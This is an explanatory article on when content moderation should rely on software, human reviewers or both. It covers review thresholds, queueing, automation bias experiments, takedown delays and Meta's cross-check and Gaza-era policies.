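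For example, suppose there is only one type of post, with a lifetime of 400 periods and an avoidable loss of 0.5 per period. The recommended scaling factor is one divided by the square root of the lifetime, or 0.05. The scaled loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 = 10, so new posts join the queue as long as no more than ten are waiting. During a rush, the queue fills up and the software's decision stands for any additional posts. When the rush ends, new posts go to reviewers again without anyone changing a threshold.

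Lykouris and Weng compared this rule's regret with that of two simpler policies. Regret here means the extra loss per period relative to an ideal system with the same reviewers where no post waits long.

| Policy | Worst-case regret as posts' lifetime grows |
|---|---|
| The software decides everything | Rises at least in proportion to the lifetime |
| Every post joins the queue for review | Rises at least in proportion to the lifetime |
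| The software weighs avoidable loss against the queue | Rises no faster than the square root of the lifetime |

If posts stayed in view 100 times as long, regret could grow a hundredfold under the first two policies but only about tenfold under the third. When software decides everything, its mistakes last as long as the posts do. Sending every post to a person fails because the queue grows until most posts expire before they are reviewed. A fixed threshold can do as badly as software alone, because all the posts that arrive may fall outside the band for review. Lykouris and Weng also proved that no fixed rule based on the length of the queue can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the square root of the time posts stay in view.

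In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two, a rule that accounted for the number of posts waiting had almost no regret. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing. The simulation used invented data, so it supports considering the queue when deciding which posts to send to a person, but it doesn't show how much a real platform would gain.

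Lykouris and Weng's model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, and they leave fallible reviewers for later work. The earlier example with a 10% error rate suggests that if reviewers made mistakes, a review would prevent less loss, so fewer posts would be worth queueing. The model also assumes that how long people will keep looking at a post is known in advance, and that the harm it does stays the same throughout that time.

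### Learning only from reviewed posts

The software learns from reviewers' decisions, so it gets no new training examples of the kinds of post it never sends them.

Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The software starts with information about texts but none about videos. Texts also have much longer lifetimes, so their queue is always longer, and reviewers keep working on it and never review a video. Without evidence that videos are harmful, the software leaves them all up and never corrects the mistake. This happens even though the software favors sending types of post it has little information about for review.

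One solution is to reserve a little of the reviewers' time for learning. When the software is unsure whether a type of post is harmful on the whole, it sends a post of that type to a separate queue, which reviewers handle before all the others. Only one post can be in this queue at a time, so it takes up little of their time. In simulations, the software then quickly learned that the neglected type was harmful.

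Ordinary thresholds have the same blind spot. If reviewers only see posts that score between 0.05 and 0.90, their decisions won't show it if half of the posts scoring 0.03 are violations or a third of those scoring 0.95 are harmless. To find such errors, a platform needs an audit sample that includes posts outside that range.

### Which post should a reviewer see first?

The order in which queued posts are reviewed also matters. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues (2021) studied how Facebook ran its queues at the time. Facebook assigned each case to a queue based on its characteristics, then ranked the cases in each queue using predicted views, severity and expected review time. It also matched cases to reviewers' skills, such as language, and could reserve a share of reviewers' time for each queue so that none stalled.

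When several classifiers supply the scores, engineers need to put those scores on the same scale. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) makes this point about social media review, where the combined ranking will put the wrong posts first if a score of 0.7 means one thing from a hate-speech classifier and another from a nudity classifier.

The choice of ranking rule can change the order completely, as these three invented posts show:

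| Post | Probability of a violation | Views in the last hour | Expected further views | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam link | 0.85 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Threat | 0.40 | 200 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Health rumour | 0.30 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2 |

Ranking by probability puts the spam first. Ranking by probability times recent views puts the rumour first. Ranking by probability times expected further views puts the threat first, just ahead of the rumour. Also accounting for severity puts the threat far ahead of the spam and the rumour.

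In *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) report that platforms use all three rules that leave out severity. They argue that even the rule based on expected views wastes reviewers' time, because it doesn't account for the option of waiting to see whether a post becomes popular.

In their example, a text and a video arrive each period, and the platform can review only one post. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, for a total of 10. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then lose their audience and do no more harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. A video therefore does 15 units of harm on average, and a rule based on expected views always picks the new video. Texts are never reviewed, which results in 10 units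 of harm per period. The platform does better to review the text first and return to the video only if it goes viral. The delay allows 3 units of harm per period, and half the time the platform reviews a viral video instead of a new text, which then does 10 units. The average harm is 8 units per period, a fifth less than under the first rule.

Gocmen and colleagues rank posts for human review by multiplying the probability of a violation by the sum of recent views and predicted further views. They cap the prediction so that a post with a small chance of an enormous audience doesn't go ahead of everything else. They simulated the method using the real view histories of YouTube videos and invented violation probabilities. It reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules, or achieved the same result with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

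The right order also depends on what happens to a post while it waits. If software can remove posts by itself, doubtful cases should come first, because a reviewer adds little to a case with a probability of 0.95. If a person must approve every removal, that case is among the most urgent, because the expected loss from leaving the post up is 3.8 in the earlier example. For platforms that require this approval, *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) suggests sending reviewers a mix of the most toxic posts and the most uncertain ones.

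### Extra checks for selected accounts

Platforms can also route cases according to who posted them. Under Meta's cross-check programme, when the ordinary system finds a violation by certain users, the post stays up until it has had additional human review. Reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* made the programme widely known in September 2021, and the Oversight Board published an opinion on it in December 2022.

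Meta justified the programme by arguing that some wrong removals do unusual damage, such as silencing a news organisation during a major event. The company tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, and the Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. It was reasonable to have some way of catching the worst of them.

The Board objected that cross-check treated users unequally and seemed designed mainly to serve Meta's business interests. The lists included commercially important accounts, while ordinary users had no such protection, however valuable their posts. Decisions took more than five days on average, and meanwhile posts that Meta had already identified as violations could keep spreading. Meta also had no data on whether the extra reviews produced more accurate decisions than its normal process.

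The two-threshold rule supports part of Meta's case. A larger audience increases the harm from a wrong removal, so more removals are worth checking, but it also increases the harm from a missed violation. If both harms are ten times as great, the band for review widens to between 0.005 and 0.99, but removal is still the better provisional decision above a probability of one-third. An account's prominence is therefore a good reason to review its posts sooner, but not to leave a likely violation up in the meantime.

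The Board recommended that Meta separate users whose speech matters for human rights from its business partners, hide posts suspected of severe violations while they await review, and publicly mark some of the protected accounts. In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt most of the recommendations in full or in part, but it refused to mark the accounts, arguing that this could make their owners targets. By then it had also added a second form of cross-check, open to posts by any user. This second form ranks cases by factors such as the topic's sensitivity, the post's likely reach and the probability that the removal is a mistake. Being on a list still counts in a user's favour, however.

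## Does a human check correct the software's mistakes?

A human check helps only if reviewers undo many of the software's wrong decisions and few of its right ones. On the invented platform with 10 million posts a day, the classifier flagged 90,000 posts that broke a rule and 49,500 that did not. Suppose that the platform removes them all, and that reviewers then check every removal and mistakenly undo 5% of the correct ones. The result depends on how many of the wrong ones they undo:

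| Check | Wrong removals that remain | Violations put back up | Precision of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49,500 | 0 | 65% |
| Reviewers undo 60% of wrong flags | 19,800 | 4,500 | 81% |
| Reviewers undo 20% of wrong flags | 39,600 | 4,500 | 68% |

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the losses used in the two-threshold rule: 2 for a wrong removal, 4 for a missed violation and 0.2 for a review. The team that undoes 60% of the wrong flags saves 59,400 a day by restoring harmless posts. It loses 18,000 by restoring violations and 27,900 in reviewing time, so the platform gains 13,500 a day. The team that undoes 20% has the same losses but saves only 19,800, so the platform would do better with no check. Reviewers have to undo about 46% of the wrong flags to break even.

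As software gets more accurate, mistaken reversals matter more. By TikTok's own figures, about 10 of every 400 automated removals are wrong. A reviewer who checked all 400 and reversed 60% of the wrong removals and 5% of the correct ones would restore 6 harmless posts and about 20 violations. TikTok's reviewers may well do better, since the company automates only removals it considers clear-cut. But if they still reversed 60% of the wrong removals, they would have to reverse fewer than about 1.5% of the correct ones to restore more harmless posts than violations.

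### How many planted errors do people catch?

Platforms don't publish either rate. Researchers estimate them by giving people suggestions that contain deliberate errors. They can also use this method to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

The largest of these experiments used tables of figures instead of posts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. Each person saw ten tables, and in the last seven, four of the suggestions were wrong. How many errors people caught depended on the kind of error:

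| Error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% |
| Correct figure for the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the written rules for what counts | 31% |

People were good at comparing a number with a table but poor at applying a definition, even though the rules were on the screen. In one table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it, and seeing why it was right took specialist knowledge. Moderation errors often resemble the errors in applying a definition, because the reviewer has to decide whether a policy covers a post. If reviewers on the hypothetical platform caught 31% of wrong flags, they would fall well short of the 46% they need to break even.

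Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their figures reflect both automation bias and the difficulty of the task. However, people who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did and were less accurate overall, which points to bias.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to moderation. The researchers asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Each feed had ten harmless posts and two illegal ones based on German court cases, and participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.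 In both AI groups, the AI's help was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

When the AI was wrong, 46% of people with a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. The two groups faced the same errors, so the gap comes from how the AI presented them. When the AI was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw arguments on both sides also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

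The most damaging errors were plausible but wrong suggestions, such as the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on incitement to hatred. Participants found it easier to reject a provision unrelated to the post. This is a problem for platforms because the errors a good model still makes are likely to be plausible.

These rates also show when a person improves on the AI. If people behaved the same way however often the AI was wrong, the share of correct decisions would be:

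| How often the AI is right | AI alone | Person with one suggestion | Person with arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 81% |

If the AI were more than about 80% accurate, these participants would make its decisions worse, because they would reject more correct suggestions than wrong ones. They were members of the public choosing between legal categories, and trained reviewers should do better. Even so, reviewers who reject correct suggestions 13% of the time, as the single-suggestion group did, must catch many errors to make up for it.

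Choosing the right provision did not make people more restrained either. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 81.5% of people who saw a single suggestion wanted severe action such as removal, compared with 91.7% of those who saw both sides. This difference could also be due to chance.

### Are people and software better together?

Most research on combining people with AI comes from outside moderation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

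Newer experiments have not changed this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the totals. In October 2026, it found that humans and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.52. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found the same pattern in fact-checking, a task closer to moderation. In its experiment, 233 people who received AI advice averaged 66% accuracy, while the AI alone scored 70%.

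The relevant comparison depends on what a platform would do otherwise. AI advice will probably help reviewers who would have judged the posts unaided, but adding a reviewer may not help if the software would have acted alone.

The mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when each arrangement works best. In the model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, such as how harmful a post is. Each has some of the available clues, and more clues make an estimate stronger. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

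The person in the model knows how reliable the AI is but treats its estimate as independent of their own, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. For example, a reviewer notices a slur, sees that the software has flagged the post, and feels doubly sure, even though the software flagged it because of the same slur.

Let k be the strength of what anyone would know before looking at the post, h the strength of the person's own information and a that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

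- person alone: 1/(k + h)
- AI alone: 1/(k + a)
- person with the AI's advice: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a

The term 2λa/T² is the price of overlap. It is zero when the AI's clues are all new to the person, and it grows as more of them are repeats. With k and h both set to 1 and an overlap of 0.6, the best arrangement changes as the AI gets stronger:

| Strength of the AI | Error of person alone | Error of AI alone | Error of person with advice | Best arrangement |
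|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Person with advice |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |

At this overlap, the AI's advice does harm when its strength is below 0.4 and helps above that. Once the AI's strength passes about 1.2, it should decide alone. If the overlap is below one half, advice from even a weak AI helps. At an overlap of 0.3, a person with advice is the best choice until the AI is about 2.2 times as strong as the person. When the overlap is above 0.75, the stronger of the person and the AI should always decide alone.

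According to the model, a more accurate AI does not automatically make reviewers redundant. Meta claims that its AI systems now make fewer mistakes than people do, but a reviewer who has information the AI lacks could still improve its decisions, for example someone who speaks the dialect in a video or follows the local dispute behind a threat. A reviewer who sees only the same text and policy has much less to add. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap between what the AI and reviewers contribute.

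A perfectly rational person would never do worse with advice, because they would discount any clues in it that they already had. In the model, all the harm comes from misusing the advice. Amin and colleagues cite some evidence that experts do misuse it, a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. But nobody has measured the overlap between reviewers and moderation software, so a platform can't yet use the thresholds to decide which posts to automate.

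*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) takes a more practical approach. As Amin and colleagues describe it, the method does not need a theory of how people think. It assumes that a person's chance of classifying a case correctly depends only on the probability that the AI's signal implies. A platform could then measure how often reviewers are right at each score and let either the software or the reviewers decide, whichever is more accurate. Suppose that at a score of 0.95 the software is right 95% of the time and reviewers who see the score are right 92% of the time. The software should decide those posts. If the software is right 60% of the time at a score of 0.60 and reviewers who see the score are right 80% of the time, the reviewers should decide those posts.

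Amin and colleagues object that the assumption usually fails when the reviewer and the software rely on the same evidence, as they often do in moderation. Two posts can both score 0.60 while one is easy for a reviewer and the other is hard for the same reason it was hard for the software. Measuring reviewers' accuracy at each score is still a sensible start, because a platform could then see where its checks add nothing.

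### How well do reviewers judge on their own?

Reviewers often disagree. In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be sacrificed and hanged. A news outlet posted a video of the speech on Facebook, where people shared it about 20,000 times. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Meta's policy experts then ruled that it did not, and the Oversight Board agreed. If only one of the two reviewers had checked the video, the outcome would have depended on which one it was.

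Some posts have no clear answer, for people or for AI. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate-speech policy modelled on X's. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six AI models that reason in steps before answering judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to choose, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer.

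Davidson also compared the models' choices with those of people. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth where it reasoned most, they agreed 51% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so these figures can't show whether the person or the model was out of line with majority opinion. They suggest that on the hardest cases, a check by a different judge may replace one defensible answer with another.

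Reviewers can also lean consistently to one side. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site. They added a single persuasive cue, such as "This is the platform's rule", to real disputes and asked 50 people to judge 70 disputes each, saying which side they supported. Half worked alone, and the other half saw advice that was labelled as AI but that the researchers had written from the majority verdicts and reasons of the site's volunteer reviewers.

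| Cue added to the dispute | People judging alone | People with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a rule | Shift towards the merchant | Larger shift |
| Threatening a penalty | Shift towards the merchant | Smaller shift |
| Mentioning compensation | Shift towards the merchant | Smaller shift |
| Using technical language | Shift towards the merchant | No clear shift |
| Writing at greater length | Shift towards the merchant | Smaller shift |
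| Adding a link to a source | No clear shift | Shift towards the merchant |

Participants often read the same cue differently depending on who used it. For example, they saw a merchant's offer of compensation as sincere but a customer's request for a discount as opportunistic. The AI's advice reduced four of the five biases, partly by directing attention back to the disputed facts. But it made participants trust cited rules even more, and it lent credibility to links that led nowhere. One participant assumed the AI had checked the links.

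The experiment had 25 people in each group and tested ten cues, so some of these results may be due to chance. The advice was probably better than a typical model's, because it came from majority verdicts. Still, the experiment shows that good advice can correct one bias and create another, so a platform needs to test how advice affects its own reviewers.

Even without advice, people make a lot of mistakes. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people moderated comments from a Korean hate-speech dataset for a fictional news site, and accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. In the two-threshold example, raising the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 25% narrows the range of probabilities where a review is worthwhile from 0.11–0.73 to 0.20–0.52. Professional reviewers have more training than the study's participants, but they have less time and see far more disturbing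 material.

Reviewers usually work under quotas. A reviewer who makes 400 judgements in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including any time spent looking up the policy or the background to a post. Participants in the German reporting experiment took over three minutes per report, though they also had to write down their reasons. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an initial suggestion when they had little time to decide. A tight quota can therefore lead reviewers to routinely approve whatever the software did.

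The material itself also harms reviewers. Park and colleagues review research linking the job to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and some reviewers quit because of it. Some protections seem to work for images. In earlier experiments, greying or blurring pictures improved reviewers' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy.

Text is harder to soften because the harm is in its meaning. Park and colleagues tested software that hid which group a comment attacked, or replaced offensive phrases with milder ones. Some participants could click to see the original wording. People rated the modified comments as less severe and were just as accurate, but they felt no less tired or upset afterwards than people who read the originals. In interviews, many said the software gave them time to prepare. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether softer text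 would protect someone who reads hate speech every day for months.

### Ways to make checks more reliable

One remedy is to have reviewers judge a post before they see the software's answer. Amin and colleagues give a medical example that works equally well for posts. Suppose that one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that a reviewer and a program each catch 70% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts. If only one of them has looked at a post and flagged it, the chance that it breaks the rule is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83%. If the reviewer just copies the program, the chance stays at 6.5%.

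Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion can reduce overreliance. But such designs take more effort, and people often find them less pleasant to use. In moderation, hiding the software's score is not enough, because a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged posts already knows that the software classified each post as a likely violation. A platform would have to mix in posts that the software had left up. This would take more reviewing time, but it would also uncover some missed violations.

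When reviewers see the software's output, the German experiment supports showing them arguments on both sides. This helps most when the AI is often wrong. At the rates measured in that experiment, a single suggestion gives better results once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, assuming the small difference between the two designs when the advice is correct is real. A platform could therefore keep single suggestions for routine cases and show both sides when the software's confidence is low. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

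Platforms can also measure how often reviewers catch the software's errors by planting test cases, which are posts with known answers and a deliberately wrong suggestion. Beck and colleagues propose spreading these tests throughout the work. If 1% of a reviewer's 400 daily cases were planted errors, the platform would need about 23 working days to estimate their catch rate to within 10 percentage points. For a team of 350, one day of tests would be enough to estimate the average catch rate to within about 3 points. Platforms could also plant posts with known answers and correct suggestions to measure how often reviewers mistakenly reverse the software. An audit sample, by contrast, estimates the errors of the whole system.

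The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In the experiment with emissions tables, a test using only typing errors would have given a catch rate of 82%, while one using only misapplied rules would have given 31%.

Small details of the reviewing screen also affect how often people reject the software's suggestions. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and those people rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. If a moderation system lets reviewers confirm a removal with one click but requires a written reason to undo it, they will undo fewer wrong removals. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person spot mistakes and another correct them, so that spotting a mistake doesn't mean extra work for the person who spots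 it.

A bonus alone is unlikely to help much. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and the offer made no difference. The amount was small, but people also can't apply a rule they don't understand, whatever the bonus. Training looks more promising, though none of these experiments compared trained reviewers with untrained ones.

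If training works, a smaller team could do better. Suppose 350 reviewers check all the flags on the invented platform and catch 31% of the wrong ones. They restore about 15,300 harmless posts and 4,500 violations a day. If 175 better-trained reviewers checked a random half of the flags and caught 80% of the wrong ones, while still reversing 5% of correct removals, they would restore 19,800 harmless posts and 2,250 violations. Choosing the most doubtful half would probably improve the result. The platform could also give the smaller team more time for each post, but it would then save less overall.

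### When an LLM checks the reviewer

Suppose an LLM gives a second opinion on each of a reviewer's decisions and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. The reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the LLM 15% and the senior reviewer 5%. If the reviewer and the LLM make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 22% of posts, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.6%.

If the LLM shares half of the reviewer's mistakes, the two disagree on only 15% of posts, and the final error rate is about 5.8%. Shared mistakes go uncaught because they cause no disagreement. The model that first flagged a post is therefore a poor choice for the second opinion, since it is likely to repeat its own mistake.

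Davidson's results suggest that second opinions would be most useful for catching mistakes on easy posts. When a model answers quickly and a reviewer disagrees, one of them has probably made a mistake that a senior reviewer can identify. Models disagreed with people 37% to 49% of the time on the posts they reasoned about longest, so a senior reviewer would receive many cases with no obvious right answer.

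The length of a model's reasoning could help a platform choose which posts need a person, especially when the model's stated probabilities are unreliable. When Davidson grouped pairs by the slurs they contained, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning was between 0.85 and 0.93, but for single decisions it was only 0.15 to 0.19. A platform could therefore use reasoning length to find categories of post that need experienced reviewers, but it would be a weak guide to whether a particular post needs one.

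## When should the software act before a person looks?

People keep seeing a post while it waits for a reviewer. If most of its audience sees it in the first few hours, removing it the next day protects few people. This is the argument for letting software act first and having people check afterwards. But harmless posts also get most of their views in those first hours, so a mistaken removal does most of its damage before anyone can correct it.

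### How quickly do posts find their audience?

*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) used Twitter's newly public view counts to track about 5,000 tweets through their first day. The median tweet collected half of its first-day views within 80 minutes. In a larger sample, views came in fastest an average of 72 seconds after posting. Two-thirds of tweets gained no more than 10% in views over the following two days.

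Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tracked Facebook posts from news pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The sample was 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). The median post took three hours to draw half of its likes, comments and shares, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite longer half-lives of 20 hours for Instagram and almost nine days for YouTube, so less of a post's engagement happens there during a day's wait for a reviewer.

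Facebook mostly removed posts late, and Edelson and colleagues estimated that the removals prevented only 24% to 30% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have drawn. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) had found similar results for American news pages around the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In normal times, the median removal came after 21 hours, and removals prevented 21% of engagement. Six days after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1%. Neither team could see posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and both could miss posts that disappeared within hours, so the figures exclude the fastest automated removals.

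Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as it applies them, so outsiders can time the decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found a median delay of 7.1 seconds for the "porn" label, which software nearly always applies, and 8.4 days for "rude", which staff apply by hand. Some of those 8.4 days probably pass before anyone complains. Still, if people stop reading Bluesky posts about as quickly as they stop reading tweets, most people who will ever read a rude reply have read it long before the label appears.

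### What does a day's delay cost?

Schneider and Rizoiu's model treats a harmful post as something that sets off more harmful posts. Let n be the average number that each one sets off directly. As long as n is below 1 the chain eventually dies out, and one post leads to 1/(1 − n) posts in total, counting itself. If the platform removes every post in the chain after a fixed delay, only the reactions that arrive before removal count. Call their number d. The share of harm avoided is then

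(n − d) / (1 − d)

For tweets tagged #climatescam in late 2022, n was typically 0.75 and half of a post's direct reactions came within about 7.5 minutes. Left alone, one post would lead to a chain of four. By the time 24 hours have passed, 86% of the direct reactions have arrived, so d is 0.65 and the chain still reaches 2.8 posts. Removal after a day therefore avoids 29% of the harm. The same formula gives these results for other delays:

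| Delay before removal | Direct reactions already made | Posts in the chain | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.0 | 75% |
| 7.5 minutes | 50% | 1.6 | 60% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 2.8 | 29% |
| 1 week | 92% | 3.2 | 20% |

Late removal prevents more harm than the second column suggests, because the reactions it prevents would have set off others. It works best on the most contagious posts. Tweets tagged #americafirst were less contagious (n = 0.44), and Schneider and Rizoiu found that removing them after 24 hours would avoid 13% of the harm. To avoid 20%, the platform would have had to remove them within 2.2 hours.

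These results probably overstate how well slow moderation works. The researchers assumed that the platform finds every later post in the chain and removes it on the same schedule. They also counted posts instead of viewers, and they fitted the model to all tweets under each hashtag, assuming that harmful ones spread like the rest.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, counted viewers of illegal posts in a simulation of 10,006 accounts linked in the way real Twitter users were. Simulated users posted, read their feeds and reshared, while the platform removed illegal posts at a steady rate. Removal eliminated at least 95% of exposure to illegal posts when the average delay was under nine hours, and about 60% when it was one day. Once the average passed 46 days, removal made no noticeable difference to how much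 illegal content was in circulation.

Platforms' own records show delays much longer than a day. Truong and colleagues used the EU database's 2024 records to estimate that illegal content stayed up for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube before it was removed. Even at TikTok's rate, about 85% of the illegal posts would still be up after a day. But the sample is unusual, because platforms classify less than 1% of what they remove as illegal, and more than nine in ten of YouTube's entries were copyright cases.

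Letting software act first would shorten these delays less than it seems, because it saves hours or days only on the posts that software flags. Most platforms report a median response of under 24 hours once somebody has notified them, so most of the long delays probably come before any person or program has noticed the post. Legal deadlines don't shorten that earlier wait either, since they run from the notice. When Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 random Bluesky posts themselves, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labelled.

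Automation is not always fast either. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation around an election, found that Facebook consistently took some actions a month after the posts appeared. Reviewers may have been working in batches, or software may have been running on a schedule.

### Three tests for acting first

Whether the software should act before a person reviews the content depends on how bad the harm is, whether it can be repaired, how much context could change the decision, and how easily the platform can undo a mistake.

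A platform can restore a wrongly removed post but often not its audience, so it is easy to overrate how reversible a removal is. If Facebook wrongly removes a post at once and restores it two days later, the post has missed the period in which posts usually draw five-sixths of their engagement. The platform can promote the restored post as if it were new, but that doesn't help if the news in it is out of date. Religion Unplugged's *Oversight Board Urges Meta To Address Information Gaps After Syria Case* describes a post with a speech urging on fighters of HTS, the Syrian rebel group. Meta's software removed it within minutes under the company's rules on dangerous organisations, and the next day HTS took Damascus. A majority of the Board later found the removal inconsistent with Meta's human rights responsibilities, but by then the post was no longer useful for following the advance.

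Applied to six kinds of content, the tests give quite different answers:

| Content | Harm if it stays up | Could context change the verdict? | Can the platform undo a mistake? | What should happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse image | Severe and permanent | Hardly ever | Mostly, if the account survives | Software blocks it |
| Live-streamed attack | Severe, growing by the minute | Seldom during the attack | Only partly, as the moment has passed | Software cuts the stream, a person checks within minutes |
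| Scam | Lost money, often for good | Sometimes | Mostly | Software holds it |
| Intimate image shared without consent | Severe and permanent | Yes, since consent is invisible | Mostly | Software hides it on a complaint, a person confirms |
| War footage | Distress, sometimes danger to those shown | Very often | Poorly | Software adds a warning screen, a person decides |
| Political insult | Usually slight | Very often | Poorly in a live debate | Nothing, until a person decides |

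For known child abuse images, a person should check each image when it is added to the list. A mistake at that stage can affect every copy of an image. The Oversight Board describes a case in which a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to Meta's bank of banned images, and software then removed copies all over the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Having a second person check each new entry would take very little work compared with checking each match. But if an image matches nothing on a list, a person should confirm what it shows before the user loses an account.

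There is no time to queue a live-streamed attack for review, so the software has to act first. It may cut off a witness or a news channel, so a reviewer has to be available within minutes. Clips shared afterwards are closer to war footage, because many of the people posting them are reporting or condemning the attack.

Scams suit automatic holds because victims can lose money within minutes of seeing a post, while an honest advertiser whose post is held by mistake usually loses only some sales. TikTok has been slow to act on fraud. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 54 days for illegal fraud, compared with one day for child endangerment.

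Intimate images are harder to judge because a picture that a couple chose to publish can look identical to one that an ex-partner leaked. The Board proposes treating signs that AI made or altered such an image as evidence that the person shown did not consent. It also criticised Meta for relying on press coverage. After media reports, Meta had added a fake nude of an American public figure to its bank of images for automatic removal, but it had not added one of an Indian public figure whose case the press had not covered. Most victims never make the news, so a complaint from the person in the picture should be enough to hide it until a reviewer has looked. Some people will file false complaints, for example to harass adult performers, but wrongly hiding a picture for a few hours does less damage than letting others copy a leaked one.

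Software can sometimes detect that context matters even if it can't judge that context. After the breast cancer case, Meta updated Instagram's systems to look for related words and other signals. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed to human review.

Insults are among the least urgent cases. In 2021 Facebook removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board (2021) agreed that the comment broke the bullying rule but found that removing it restricted free expression disproportionately. An insult like that does so little harm in a day that the platform can wait for a reviewer.

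### Israel and Gaza, October 2023

Hamas's attacks on Israel on 7 October 2023, and the Israeli military campaign in Gaza that followed, brought a surge of violent footage to Facebook and Instagram. Meta lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, accepting more wrong removals for the sake of safety. It also put videos that its specialists had judged to be violations into its matching banks, so that software would remove every copy. To limit the damage from mistakes, it did not count those matches as strikes against users' accounts. The measures were temporary, but Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

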